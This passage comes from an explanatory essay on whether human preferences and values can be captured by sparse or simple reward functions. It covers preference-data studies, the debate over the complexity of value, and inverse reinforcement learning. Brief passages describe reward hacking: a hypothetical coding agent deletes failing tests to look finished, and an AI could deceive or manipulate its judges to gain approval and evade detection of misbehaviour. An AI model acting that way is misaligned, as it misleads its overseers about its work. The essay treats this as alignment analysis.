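| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

Movva and colleagues tested how much the features explain by using them to predict which response won. They scored the predictions by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The features averaged 0.672, and a reward model trained on the same data reached 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

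Restricting the prediction to a few readable features lost fairly little, since the features kept 84% of the improvement that the full embeddings gave. This implies that the embeddings had already lost about a fifth of what the reward model could predict, which accounts for most of the shortfall.

This is the best evidence here that a short list can predict many choices. But the researchers chose the figures of 32 and four rather than measuring them. They report that larger settings gave more redundant features and hardly improved predictions. A better count is the number of features that reliably predicted choices, which was 47 across five collections, or about nine per collection. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* gives a similar figure, with five to ten concepts accounting for much of the preference signal in each of six collections.

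The features also seem to correspond to reasons people give. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 explanations with the features active in each pair. At least one of the four active features matched the explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. Each feature matched between 32 and 866 of the 5,000 explanations.

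A few considerations per choice can add up to many across choices. If each comparison involved four of the 32 features, chosen at random, we would expect 17 comparisons to cover about 90% of the features. Some real considerations are more common than others, so the full list would take longer to appear, and the rare ones would be easiest to miss.

Movva and colleagues changed how a reward model treated one consideration without disturbing the others. LMArena visitors often preferred a response that complied with a harmful request to one that refused. The researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the clearest examples and retrained the model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%), and its results on other tests stayed about the same. We would expect this if the reward is roughly a sum of separate parts.

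### Preferences as a list of principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) compresses preference data into written principles. A language model proposes principles that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program then groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group and tests how well each predicts the recorded choices. The best five form a "constitution", which a language model uses to judge new pairs of outputs.

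The researchers derived principles from 65 comparisons in the AlpacaEval dataset and tested them on 65 others. OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with the majority of annotators 68.5% of the time with the principles and 72.6% without them. GPT-4o had already learned most of the annotators' preferences in training, so this test couldn't show how much of those preferences the principles captured.

In a harder test that reversed every label, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 26.9% of the time without principles and 66.4% of the time with five principles derived from the reversed data. The principles clearly carried information, but Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few reversed principles can put the model into an "opposite persona", which also reverses its judgement on comparisons that the principles don't cover. Five principles may therefore be enough to redirect a model that has already learned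 people's preferences, even though they are far from a complete description of those preferences.

The principles also show a trade-off between breadth and accuracy. In PRISM, a principle favouring overly long responses applied to 96.9% of pairs but predicted the choice only 57.7% of the time. A principle favouring numbered lists was right 71.6% of the time but applied to only 17.7% of pairs. A short list of such principles will get many choices wrong.

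Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that quite different constitutions can fit the same data equally well, and that a principle can predict choices without being anyone's reason for them. In three of six runs on AlpacaEval, the constitution included a preference for verbose or redundant responses, which the annotators probably weren't looking for. The number of considerations researchers find also depends on their method. Movva and colleagues found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences with their method as with Inverse Constitutional AI.

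### What a short list can leave out

Preference data can reveal a consideration only if the responses being compared differ in it. If both responses in every pair are equally honest, the choices contain no information about honesty, however much people value it. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models, and Movva and colleagues found that they differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's came from one model, prompted to give four responses with diverse values, and they differed more in content, such as whether they discussed social justice. A reward fitted to one dataset would therefore contain different features from a reward fitted to the other, even if the same people had labelled both.

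People's judgements also depend on context. Flippant jokes raise a response's predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lower it in HH-RLHF, so a reward function that covers all three has to include the setting, perhaps with a separate weight for jokes in each one. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun et al., 2024) gives the example of a chef who wants mushrooms that taste good and a collector who wants ones that look exotic. Each person's reward can be sparse, but a reward that serves both has to include taste, appearance and who is asking.

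The sustainability result in the table shows that a feature's weight can be misleading out of context. Responses that emphasised sustainability did much worse in Community Alignment, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to those questions. The annotators probably disliked irrelevant advice. A reward model that learned a general penalty for sustainability would be wrong whenever someone asked about it.

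A single feature can be very complicated. *SparseRM* (2025) lists the ten features inside a language model that were most useful for judging answers on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. One is labelled "WRONG, untrue remarks". A reward that subtracts a point for untrue remarks is as feature-sparse as possible, because it depends on only one feature. Its description complexity is still enormous, because any program that computes the feature has to distinguish untrue remarks from true ones. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes one feature that covers ethical considerations including privacy, respect and responsible communication. Giving that feature a weight doesn't settle what to do when one person's privacy conflicts with respect for another.

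Some preferences may not divide into features at all. Peng and colleagues, who ask users which features matter to them, acknowledge that a person may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size. We could add "is a football" to the list of features, but if we did this for every object, the list would be at least as long as a list of the objects.

### Differences between people

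If people differ in only a few ways, their rewards will be low-rank. Findeis and colleagues derived separate constitutions for two groups of PRISM participants who were born in different regions and had unusual opinions of particular chatbots. The first group's constitution matched 77% of that group's choices but only 38% of the second group's. The first group seemed to want concise answers, while the second often wanted more detail. If that is the main difference, one shared component for length could represent both groups. However, the first group made only 30 comparisons and the second made 80, and the researchers tested each constitution on the comparisons they had derived it from.

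Bose and colleagues tested their low-rank model, LoRe, on a larger scale. They learned the shared components from 643 PRISM participants, then estimated the weights for 643 new people from about four comparisons each. LoRe predicted the new people's other choices with 71% accuracy, compared with 61% for a single reward shared by everyone. This result is hard to reconcile with the analysis by Eldagla and colleagues, who found no reliable gain from personalisation on PRISM.

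A possible explanation is that LoRe works better with scarce data. The single reward had 4,096 weights to fit, and the 643 people supplied only about 2,500 comparisons. A second experiment, on summaries of Reddit posts, supports this explanation. Bose and colleagues trained on 20 annotators and tested on 20 others. With 100 comparisons from each training annotator, LoRe predicted the new annotators' choices with 66.2% accuracy and the single reward with 60.0%. With 150 comparisons each, the figures were 66.7% and 64.3%. The extra comparisons removed more than half of LoRe's advantage, which shouldn't have happened if the advantage came mainly from real differences between people.

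LoRe's strongest results come from simulated users, whose preferences Bose and colleagues generated by mixing the scores of ten reward models. Those preferences are low-rank by construction, so the results show that LoRe can find low-rank structure, but not that real people's preferences have it. We can't tell from the results on real people how many components are needed, because Bose and colleagues chose the number by cross-validation from a range of 2 to 50 and don't report it.

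Movva and colleagues found that annotators in Community Alignment differed most in whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. The weight on this feature had a standard deviation of 0.42 across people, compared with 0.22 for the next most variable feature. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Giving each person their own weight for this one feature, learned from 16 of their conversations, raised AUC on new comparisons by up to 1.1%.

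Eldagla and colleagues found no gain from personalisation on the same collection. This is compatible with Movva and colleagues' result, because they picked the feature that varied most and tested only annotators who had labelled many conversations. A small difference could show up there but disappear in an average over all annotators and features. Both analyses suggest that most of what predicts these choices is common to everyone. But formatting preferences are easy to detect because formatting varies in so many pairs, whereas detecting differences in moral values might require data designed to reveal them.

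### When preferences go round in a circle

Any reward function puts responses in a consistent order. Yao and colleagues cite Gérard Debreu's theorem that a real-valued function can represent preferences that are complete, transitive and continuous. A person's preferences are complete if they can compare any two options, transitive if preferring A to B and B to C means they also prefer A to C, and continuous if, roughly, tiny changes to the options don't reverse a clear preference.

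A group can violate transitivity even if every member satisfies it. Suppose three replies to a question have these scores:

| | Accuracy | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Reply B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Reply C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Three raters might each have a reward function with a single feature. One cares only about accuracy, one only about brevity and one only about warmth. When they compare replies A, B and C, two of the three may prefer A to B, two B to C, and two C to A. No single reward function can reproduce these majorities, because it would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of choices from each rater on each pair gives all three replies the same reward. It therefore predicts that each reply has a 50% chance of being chosen in every comparison, even though two thirds of the raters agree each time.

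A low-rank model can represent these raters individually. Each reply's three scores add up to 6, so warmth is 6 minus accuracy minus brevity, and two components are enough for all three people if weights can be negative. We could also add up the three people's scores to make a single reward for the group, but this gives a three-way tie and assumes that one person's point is worth as much as another's. The cycle only rules out a single reward that reproduces every majority preference. We can't infer from this example how often real groups of raters have cyclic preferences.

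One person can produce the same cycle by always choosing the reply that is better on more of the three features. They will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. The three features are enough to explain each choice, but no reward function can represent the cycle.

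## Are human values as a whole simple?

A few features can predict many of people's choices between chatbot answers, but that doesn't mean people care about only a few things. The reward for one task can be feature-sparse even when the values behind it aren't. Suppose someone's values are a weighted sum of a thousand features of the world,

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀,

with no weight equal to zero. This person has to choose between two summaries of a report, which differ only in accuracy, coverage and length. The other 997 features, such as the health of the person's children, stay the same whichever summary wins, so they cancel when we subtract one total from the other. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on that difference, so a reward with three nonzero weights predicts the choice exactly as well as V does.

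A task reward is therefore sparse partly because the task can affect few features. A household robot can change more of the thousand features than a summariser can, and a system that ran a country's hospitals could change most of them. The debate about whether human values are simple mainly concerns very capable AI systems that could change almost anything.

### The case for complexity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known case that human values are complex. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), he imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a chosen outcome happens. Its owner's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so the owner shows it the mother's photograph and sets it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the building's centre.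 The gas main explodes and throws her into the air, which moves her away from the centre but kills her.

If the owner forbids explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each patch rules out one bad outcome and leaves others, because the owner wanted her alive, uninjured and not traumatised, rather than just far from the building, and would also prefer that the family dog survived. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He accepts that a finite description of all our judgements exists, but not that it is short.

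*Value is Fragile* (2009) adds that leaving out one part of human values could destroy almost everything worth having. Yudkowsky imagines a mind with nearly all our values except the dislike of repetition, which might replay a single ideal experience forever. Another mind might value the feeling of making a discovery or finding love, but not care whether either was real. A third might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though he isn't sure this is possible. He claims that more than one omission would be this bad, not that every omission would.

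In his 2011 paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, Yudkowsky compared specifying human values to dialling a phone number. If you get nine of the ten digits of his number right, you may not reach someone who is 90% similar to him. Issawiki's *One wrong number problem* quotes the passage. The published short version, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), recommends that AI systems learn human values in detail and use them as a starting point for further reflection.

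Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an online encyclopedia entry, breaks the thesis into parts. With those parts as premises, the argument runs:

1. A very capable AI system can have almost any goal, so capability alone won't give it human values (*orthogonality*).
2. Human values contain many independent facts that no single simple rule generates (*intrinsic complexity*).
3. No short instruction happens to pick out the outcomes that people would value highly (*incompressibility*).
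4. If a powerful AI system's goal lacks a small part of human values, most of the value is lost (*fragility*).
5. Therefore, a powerful AI system won't achieve much of what people value if its goal is a short specification, fixed in advance, and it learns nothing further from people.

The final condition matters because the argument is against writing a simple goal by hand, which is a much narrower claim than "AI systems can't learn what people want". In the comments on the entry, Yudkowsky exempts what he calls "meta" solutions, such as a system that learns values from labelled examples and asks people about ambiguous cases.

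### How strong are the premises?

The usual evidence for intrinsic complexity is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*. Its many items include life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Some of these may matter only as means to others. For example, freedom may matter only because it makes people happy.

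Arbital replies that this reduction works only for a weak agent. If an agent can change the world only slightly, giving people more freedom may be a good way to make them happier. A powerful agent that cared only about happiness would have better options, such as creating huge numbers of brains and setting each to maximum happiness. Most people would object to that, which suggests that they value freedom separately from happiness. But a philosopher who thinks happiness is the only good could accept the outcome and say the objection is a mistake.

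A written list of values may also be incomplete. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people are unaware of most of the values they use to make decisions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that a person's genuine reward function is highly complex.

The argument for incompressibility is weaker. Arbital supports it by pointing out that most strings of 1,000 bytes have no shorter description. This is true, and counting shows that only about one in 10^24 can be compressed to 990 bytes. But the calculation applies to strings chosen at random, whereas human values came from evolution and learning. Those processes could have produced values that look complicated but have a short description, just as a short program can print a million digits of π.

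Arbital considers such a case, in which a very small program might, in principle, rerun evolution repeatedly until it produced a species similar to humans, then read off that species' values. Human values would then be simple by the strict definition of description complexity. Arbital excludes such programs because they would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species. So the premise has to be that no short program *that we could acceptably run* picks out human values. That is plausible, but the counting argument doesn't establish it.

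Fragility depends on how the parts of value combine. Suppose an agent divides 10 units of resources among ten goods, and spending x on a good gives a benefit of √x. Spending 1 unit on each gives ten benefits of 1. If the agent's goal leaves out one good, the agent will spend 10/9 units on each of the other nine and nothing on the tenth. Total value then falls from 10 to about 9.5 if it is the sum of the benefits, but from 1 to 0 if it is their product.

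Consciousness may well multiply the value of other goods, because it is hard to see what they would be worth if nobody experienced them. Adventure and a good reputation seem more like goods that add to the total. Fragility is therefore a reasonable worry about some parts of human values, and a designer who doesn't know which parts has reason to be careful with all of them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) also treats fragility as conditional, deriving conditions on the true values and on the alignment method's accuracy under which the method can let through an agent with catastrophic values.

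The size of the loss also depends on the standard of comparison. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* describes the view that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the value of the best achievable ones. It measures value using gambles, so the best future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the other. A future that falls far short by this measure could still be technologically advanced and full of things we care about. It would be a great loss compared with what was possible, but far better than the worthless futures in *Value is Fragile*.

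### A short reward in the brain

The opposing case starts from the observation that the genome doesn't specify all of an adult's values. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that would learn the way brains do, thinks people have a fairly simple innate reward function. It includes drives such as avoiding pain and eating when hungry. He guesses that it would fill dozens to hundreds of lines of pseudocode (an informal program), while an adult's preferences contain at least millions of bits. Neither figure is a measurement. Byrnes acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning, although he thinks much of the dispute is about how broadly to define the term.

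Byrnes compares the brain to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero's reward function is simple, giving 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Its value function, which judges how good a position is, is complicated and contains millions of bits after training. Byrnes treats an adult's preferences as similar to this value function.

For example, nobody is born wanting to prove theorems. Byrnes's account suggests that this desire grows out of innate drives such as curiosity and the wish for admiration. Yet a mathematician would probably refuse a drug that gave only the feeling of having proved a theorem. The mathematician now wants the theorem itself, so a complete description of the innate reward would not describe what this person values. A short innate reward is therefore compatible with complex adult values, and the question is whether engineers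 could use a short reward to produce the values they want.

Byrnes thinks they would first need to know much more. He estimates that the part of the innate reward behind compassion and norm-following is perhaps hundreds of lines long, and says nobody knows what those lines are. Even a correct line count could mislead because, as with a reward that penalises untrue remarks, a one-line penalty for another person's pain is short only if the program can already recognise pain.

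In 2025 Byrnes called for a field of "reward function design". He complained that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably devote a few paragraphs to what the reward should be and the rest to how to maximise it. He sees a similar bias among researchers who connect neuroscience with AI, because they study how the brain learns from rewards but neglect the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he thinks mainly compute those rewards. To illustrate the difficulty of design, he points out that penalising misbehaviour in practice means penalising getting caught, since the reward function responds only to misbehaviour that it detects.

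Optimists draw a more hopeful conclusion from the brain. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1% in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, according to Byrnes's reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. They compare engineers who train an AI to the brain's innate reward system. Belrose later explained that engineers directly update the AI's neural circuits. The argument is that evolution had only crude control over what people learn, yet most people come to care about those close to them. Engineers choose all the training data and can adjust every connection, so they should be able to do at least as well. Some optimists add that if one simple function can produce human values, many others probably can too.

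That last step doesn't follow. Reversing the sign of AlphaZero's reward is a tiny change to the program, but it would produce a player that is very good at losing. Optimists reply that this is an unusually drastic change and that brains tolerate smaller ones. Even so, the innate reward works on a particular kind of learner, one that has a human brain and body and grows up among people it can't control. If part of the reward is pleasure at other people's approval, a child can usually get more of it by being kind. An AI system that could deceive or manipulate its judges could get the same reward that way instead.

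Byrnes has proposed that people have something like this drive, which he calls Approval Reward. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he uses it to explain why people mostly behave decently. This fact is less reassuring about AI if decency depends on a specific part of the innate reward, because an AI system without that part may not develop it.

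Evolution selected people by a simple criterion, having surviving descendants, but it produced people who invented contraception and ice cream. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* argues that the failure was in what people had come to care about, not in their understanding of what leads to descendants. A simple training signal can therefore produce complicated values that fit it during training and depart from it later.

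### Short to say, if the listener already knows

Much of the disagreement about simplicity disappears once we specify what the listener already knows. *Conditional complexity*, written K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that computes x when it can use y for free. Dictating *Pride and Prejudice* over the phone takes roughly 700,000 characters, but the title is enough if the listener owns a copy. The two kinds of complexity are related by

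K(x) ≤ K(y) + K(x | y) + a small constant,

because one way to describe x from nothing is to describe y first and then describe x in terms of y. If y is enormous, x can be very long from nothing and still take only a few words to describe to someone who has y.

"Get my mother out of the building" is a good instruction for a firefighter, who already knows that she should come out alive, but a terrible one for the Outcome Pump, which has none of that background. Yudkowsky's claim is about how long the description must be for a listener with no background knowledge, so showing that a knowledgeable listener needs only a sentence doesn't refute it.

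A learned reward can be described briefly if the language model it builds on is taken as given, because it can use the knowledge already in that network. Suppose engineers take a language model with 8 billion weights and 4,096 activations in its last layer, and train only a new final layer that turns those activations into a single score. At 16 bits per weight, the new layer takes about 8 kilobytes, while the rest of the network takes 16 gigabytes, about two million times as much. This example shows that some reward fitted to people's comparisons is short given the network, but it doesn't show that the reward captures everything they value.

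Evidence about people can shorten a description too. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda pointed out that people can write a program that learns to recognise cats in pictures from examples, even though nobody can write the rule for recognising them. Another Arbital entry suggests that, similarly, the shortest function that outputs human values after seeing all the available evidence is plausibly much shorter than those values written out in full. It adds that, as of 2017, every formal proposal for such a function had quickly failed.

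The complexity of value is therefore a reason to learn rewards from people. This is difficult because a knowledgeable listener knows many concepts, and several of them may fit the same examples. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, then using the result as the basic values of more intelligent machines. In his essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky recounts objecting that such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would be able to recognise real human expressions.

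Hibbard's reply may be right about recognition, but it doesn't establish which concept the system has learned from the examples. "People are happy" and "there are smiling faces" are both short descriptions for a listener with human concepts, and both fit a collection of photographs of happy people. A contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) describes how the difference could go unnoticed. At first the AI system makes real people smile, so the method appears to work. The two goals lead to different behavior only once the system can make smiling faces without people.

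### Stating values and acting on them

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI had expected it to be hard to specify a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that language models had already solved much of this problem. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant. Barnett predicted that people would soon be able to ask such a model how good an outcome was and get an answer about as reliable as an average person's. He concluded that MIRI's researchers should consider alignment easier than they had before.

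Barnett argued that people now have a function for human values that they can inspect and use in training, however long it is. He did not claim that human values are simple or that GPT-4 cares about them. A model as large as GPT-4 can contain a very complicated function, so its success mainly shows that values can be learned from human text.

Yudkowsky thought this misread him. In May 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that the essay was about the complexity of what an AI system would need to want, not what it could predict or understand. He has also argued that a perfect evaluator of outcomes would leave that complexity unchanged, and that nobody knows how to make an AI system pursue a chosen goal. Barnett replied that having the function would still make the problem simpler, because engineers could try to connect the system to it directly instead of instilling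 something complex from scratch.

Both claims can be true if complexity is measured conditionally. "Maximise the evaluator's score" is a short goal once the evaluator is given, even if the evaluator is enormous. But the plan depends on whether the evaluator's score is good enough to maximise and whether training produces a system that pursues it.

Matching an average person on ordinary questions doesn't settle the first of these. Suppose an evaluator wrongly gives top marks to one outcome in a billion. A test on ten thousand outcomes will almost certainly miss the error, but a search through a trillion will find about a thousand such outcomes and may choose one. People also disagree about what the evaluator should estimate. Barnett had ordinary people's judgements in mind, while MIRI's researchers often mean what people would want after much more knowledge and reflection. A model could match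 ordinary judgements very well and still be a poor guide to what people would want after that reflection.

The second question is about the difference between stating values and acting on them. For example, a model might correctly explain that a programmer shouldn't delete a failing test to make a program look finished, then delete one for that reason when it works as a coding agent. The explanation shows that the model has the relevant concept, but its behaviour depends on what training rewarded. If deleting tests earned a high score, training will have made the model more likely to delete them.

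Some pessimists argue that this gap won't close by itself as models improve. A false belief about chemistry leads to bad predictions, which give the system a reason to correct it, but a system can predict chemistry well without caring about people. Critics answer that engineers can penalise bad behaviour in training just as they penalise bad predictions. That is true for situations that training covers. In new situations after training, bad predictions will still expose false beliefs, but nothing similar will expose a wrong preference unless people notice the behaviour and correct it.

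### What this means for reward models

A learning method that favours sparse rewards gives a feature zero weight unless the data show that it matters. This does no harm for the summariser, because the summariser can't affect the 997 features that never differ between summaries.

If engineers used the same reward to train an agent that could affect those features, the agent would give them no value. More comparisons between summaries wouldn't correct this. Stuart Russell has warned that a system whose objective depends on only k of n variables will often set the others to extreme values. Arbital describes the same danger for learned values. If a complete description of those values takes 1,000 bytes and the labelled data leave 50 of them undetermined, those 50 bytes could be the ones that matter most.

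Even a modest-sounding task can have this problem, because the problem depends on how much the agent can change while doing the task. The Outcome Pump could blow up a building to rescue one person from it. In the comments on the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky gives the example of getting an AI system to paint all the cars pink without also filling galaxies with pink cars. A sparse reward is a reasonable assumption when the agent's surroundings, permissions and abilities limit it to changing a few things that people have compared. When engineers relax those limits, they need new evidence about everything the agent can now affect, because a zero weight from the old task doesn't show that people don't care.

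## Can a preference for simple rewards recover what people want?

If human values are too complicated to write by hand, a machine might infer them from what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well, so every method needs a way to choose among them, and researchers usually favour simple ones. Favouring simplicity can identify the right reward function if we already know how people act on what they want. Without that knowledge, simplicity gives little basis for choosing between what a person wants and the exact opposite.

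### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Someone who always walks right along the corridor may want to reach cell 5, but a reward of zero in every cell also explains the walk. Choi and Kim (2011) point out in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that infinitely many rewards fit any observed policy.

Ng and Russell worked out which ones do. Suppose each state has its own reward, and call the action that the person takes in each state a₁. As The Gradient explains, a₁ is optimal everywhere if and only if, for every other action a,

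(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward of each state, I is the identity matrix, and the matrices P₁ and Pₐ hold the probabilities of moving between states under the two actions. The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state if the agent always takes a₁. So the condition means that a₁ leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

These are linear inequalities in the rewards, so a standard technique called linear programming can search through the rewards that satisfy them. Ng and Russell's program maximises

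(sum over states of the gap in next-state value between a₁ and the next-best action) − λ × (sum over states of |R(s)|),

with a limit on the size of each reward. The first term, the margin, favours rewards that clearly separate the observed policy from others. It needs the limit because multiplying every reward by ten would widen the margin tenfold. The second term is an *L1 penalty*, which charges λ for each unit of reward. It tends to make rewards exactly zero, because a state keeps its reward only if each unit widens the margin by more than λ.

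The table gives the program's answer for cells 1 to 5 of the corridor, in order, with γ = 0.9 and a limit of 1. In the middle column, the agent stays in cell 5 after arriving and collects that cell's reward at every later step. In the right-hand column, it collects the reward once and the episode ends.

| Penalty λ | Cell 5 pays at every step | Cell 5 pays once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1, −1, −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, −1, −1, 1 |
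| 1 | −1, −1, −1, 0, 1 | −1, −1, −1, 0, 0 |
| 1.9 | −1, 0, 0, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

With no penalty, the reward is dense, because a negative reward in every cell before the goal widens the margin. In the middle column, raising λ removes these negative rewards and leaves only the reward at the goal, which is the result we want. No value of λ does this in the right-hand column. There, the goal's reward also raises the value of the cells before it, so it widens the margin only slightly, and the penalty removes it before removing cell 1's negative reward. At λ = 1.9, only cell 1's negative reward remains. Walking right is optimal under this reward, but so is pacing between cells 3 and 4 forever.

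Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) introduce the penalty with the words "May want a sparse R". This wording is fair because the designer chooses sparsity and the behaviour doesn't require it. The penalty in the table makes rewards state-sparse. When there are too many states to list, Ng and Russell instead write the reward as a weighted sum of features, and an L1 penalty on those weights would make it feature-sparse.

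### Simplicity as a prior

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single best reward with a probability for every reward. Bayes' theorem gives

P(R | X) ∝ P(X | R) × P(R),

where X is the observed behaviour. The *prior*, P(R), is how plausible the reward was before anyone looked at the behaviour. The *likelihood*, P(X | R), multiplies together the chances of all the observed actions. The chance of action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q* is the total reward from taking that action and then acting well. A person with a high β nearly always picks the best action, and one with β = 0 chooses at random.

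The likelihood counts against the zero reward, under which each step is a coin toss and four steps straight to the goal have a probability of 6%. With the corridor's original reward and β = 10, the probability is 41%. The walk is therefore more than six times as likely under the true reward, but only because we assumed that people tend to choose actions that get them what they want.

Choi and Kim describe three possible priors. A uniform prior treats all values within a range as equally plausible, while Gaussian and Laplace priors favour values near a chosen point, such as zero. A Gaussian prior centred at zero only shrinks rewards towards zero. A Laplace prior centred there, which is equivalent to the L1 penalty, has a sharp peak and can make the most probable reward exactly zero. For example, suppose a reward of 0.3 in some state best fits the behaviour, and any other value r has a penalty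 of ½(r − 0.3)². A Gaussian prior that adds a penalty of ½r² moves the best estimate to 0.15, while a Laplace prior that adds ½|r| moves it to 0.

Ramachandran and Amir's method averages over all rewards, weighted by their probabilities, which can give the wrong behaviour. Choi and Kim give an example with five states in a row, with rewards of 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise, and the other returns to the first state. The first action is always best. But with a uniform prior, the second action is optimal in the first two states under the averaged reward, because the average includes many rewards that don't fit the behaviour. The single most probable reward gives the right policy.

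Choi and Kim also tested how much the prior matters, on grids whose reward weights they had drawn from a Gaussian distribution. With 36 weights to learn, the same method had an error of 0.83 in the weights when it used the correct prior and 4.45 when it used a uniform one, but the resulting policies were about equally good. In five tests with more weights, the correct prior gave both more accurate weights and better policies. Nobody knows the distribution that real people's rewards come from.

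A reward can depend on only a few features without being a weighted sum of them. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, used a prior over functions that gives similar states similar rewards. Apart from an overall scale, the similarity of two states with features x and y is

k(x, y) = exp(−½ Σᵢ Λᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²).

Each weight Λᵢ sets how much feature i matters. If Λᵢ is zero, two states that differ only in that feature must have the same reward. The method learns the weights together with the rewards, and a penalty pushes the weights of irrelevant features towards zero.

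Levine and colleagues tested the method on 32-by-32 grids containing coloured objects. The agent got a negative reward within three cells of one colour, but a positive reward if it was also within two cells of a second colour. All other colours were irrelevant. With 16 or more short demonstrations, the learned rewards produced behaviour as good as the true reward did. They also worked well on new grids, and adding more irrelevant colours did little harm. A method with a Laplace prior did worse because it could only learn weighted sums of features.

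The conditions of these tests strongly favoured the assumption of simplicity. The researchers built a reward that depended on two colours, and their simulated demonstrators made the kind of random errors that the method assumes.

### When we don't know how people plan

People's errors are partly systematic: they put things off, misjudge risks and forget, often in predictable ways. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore treat behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward R and a *planner* p. The planner turns a reward into a policy and includes all of a person's skills and biases. The machine observes the policy π = p(R) and has to work out both p and R from it.

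If we can choose the planner freely, any reward fits any behaviour. Observing the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, although it can resolve some of the ambiguity that remains when people act optimally. A policy's *regret* is how far its total reward falls short of the best achievable. Whatever policy the machine chooses, some reward that fits the evidence gives it at least half of the greatest regret possible.

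The natural remedy is Occam's razor, which favours the planner and reward with the shortest combined description. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that at least three absurd pairs are among the shortest:

- The person wants nothing. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces π whatever the reward is.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do. The reward is 1 for the action that π takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
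- The person wants to avoid doing what they do, and always fails. The reward is the previous one with a minus sign, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The proof starts with any pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour, including the shortest:

1. Run p on R. This produces π, so a program for π needs to be only slightly longer than a program for the pair.
2. Turn π into one of the absurd pairs, which takes a few more lines.

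So K(absurd pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c, where K is description complexity and c is a constant that is small in any reasonable programming language, which means that no explanation of the behaviour can be much shorter than the absurd ones.

The true pair also has a reversed version, which puts a minus sign in front of the reward and has the planner reverse the sign again before it starts. The behaviour stays the same, and the program is about as short. In the corridor, the walker may want to reach cell 5 and plan well, or it may hate cell 5 and reliably choose the worst action. A machine that acted on the second explanation would try to help by keeping the walker away from cell 5.

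A preference for simple rewards doesn't help here, because the simplest reward is zero, which puts all the complexity in the planner. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the three absurd pairs of planner and reward either. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex does exclude them, but it probably allows mixtures, such as the first pair in some situations and the second in the rest.

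Two opposite rewards can also both plausibly explain the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling Bob's bet in poker with a hand that probably beats his. She may want to win and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and believe from his confident play that he has the better hand.

### Assumptions that exclude the absurd pairs

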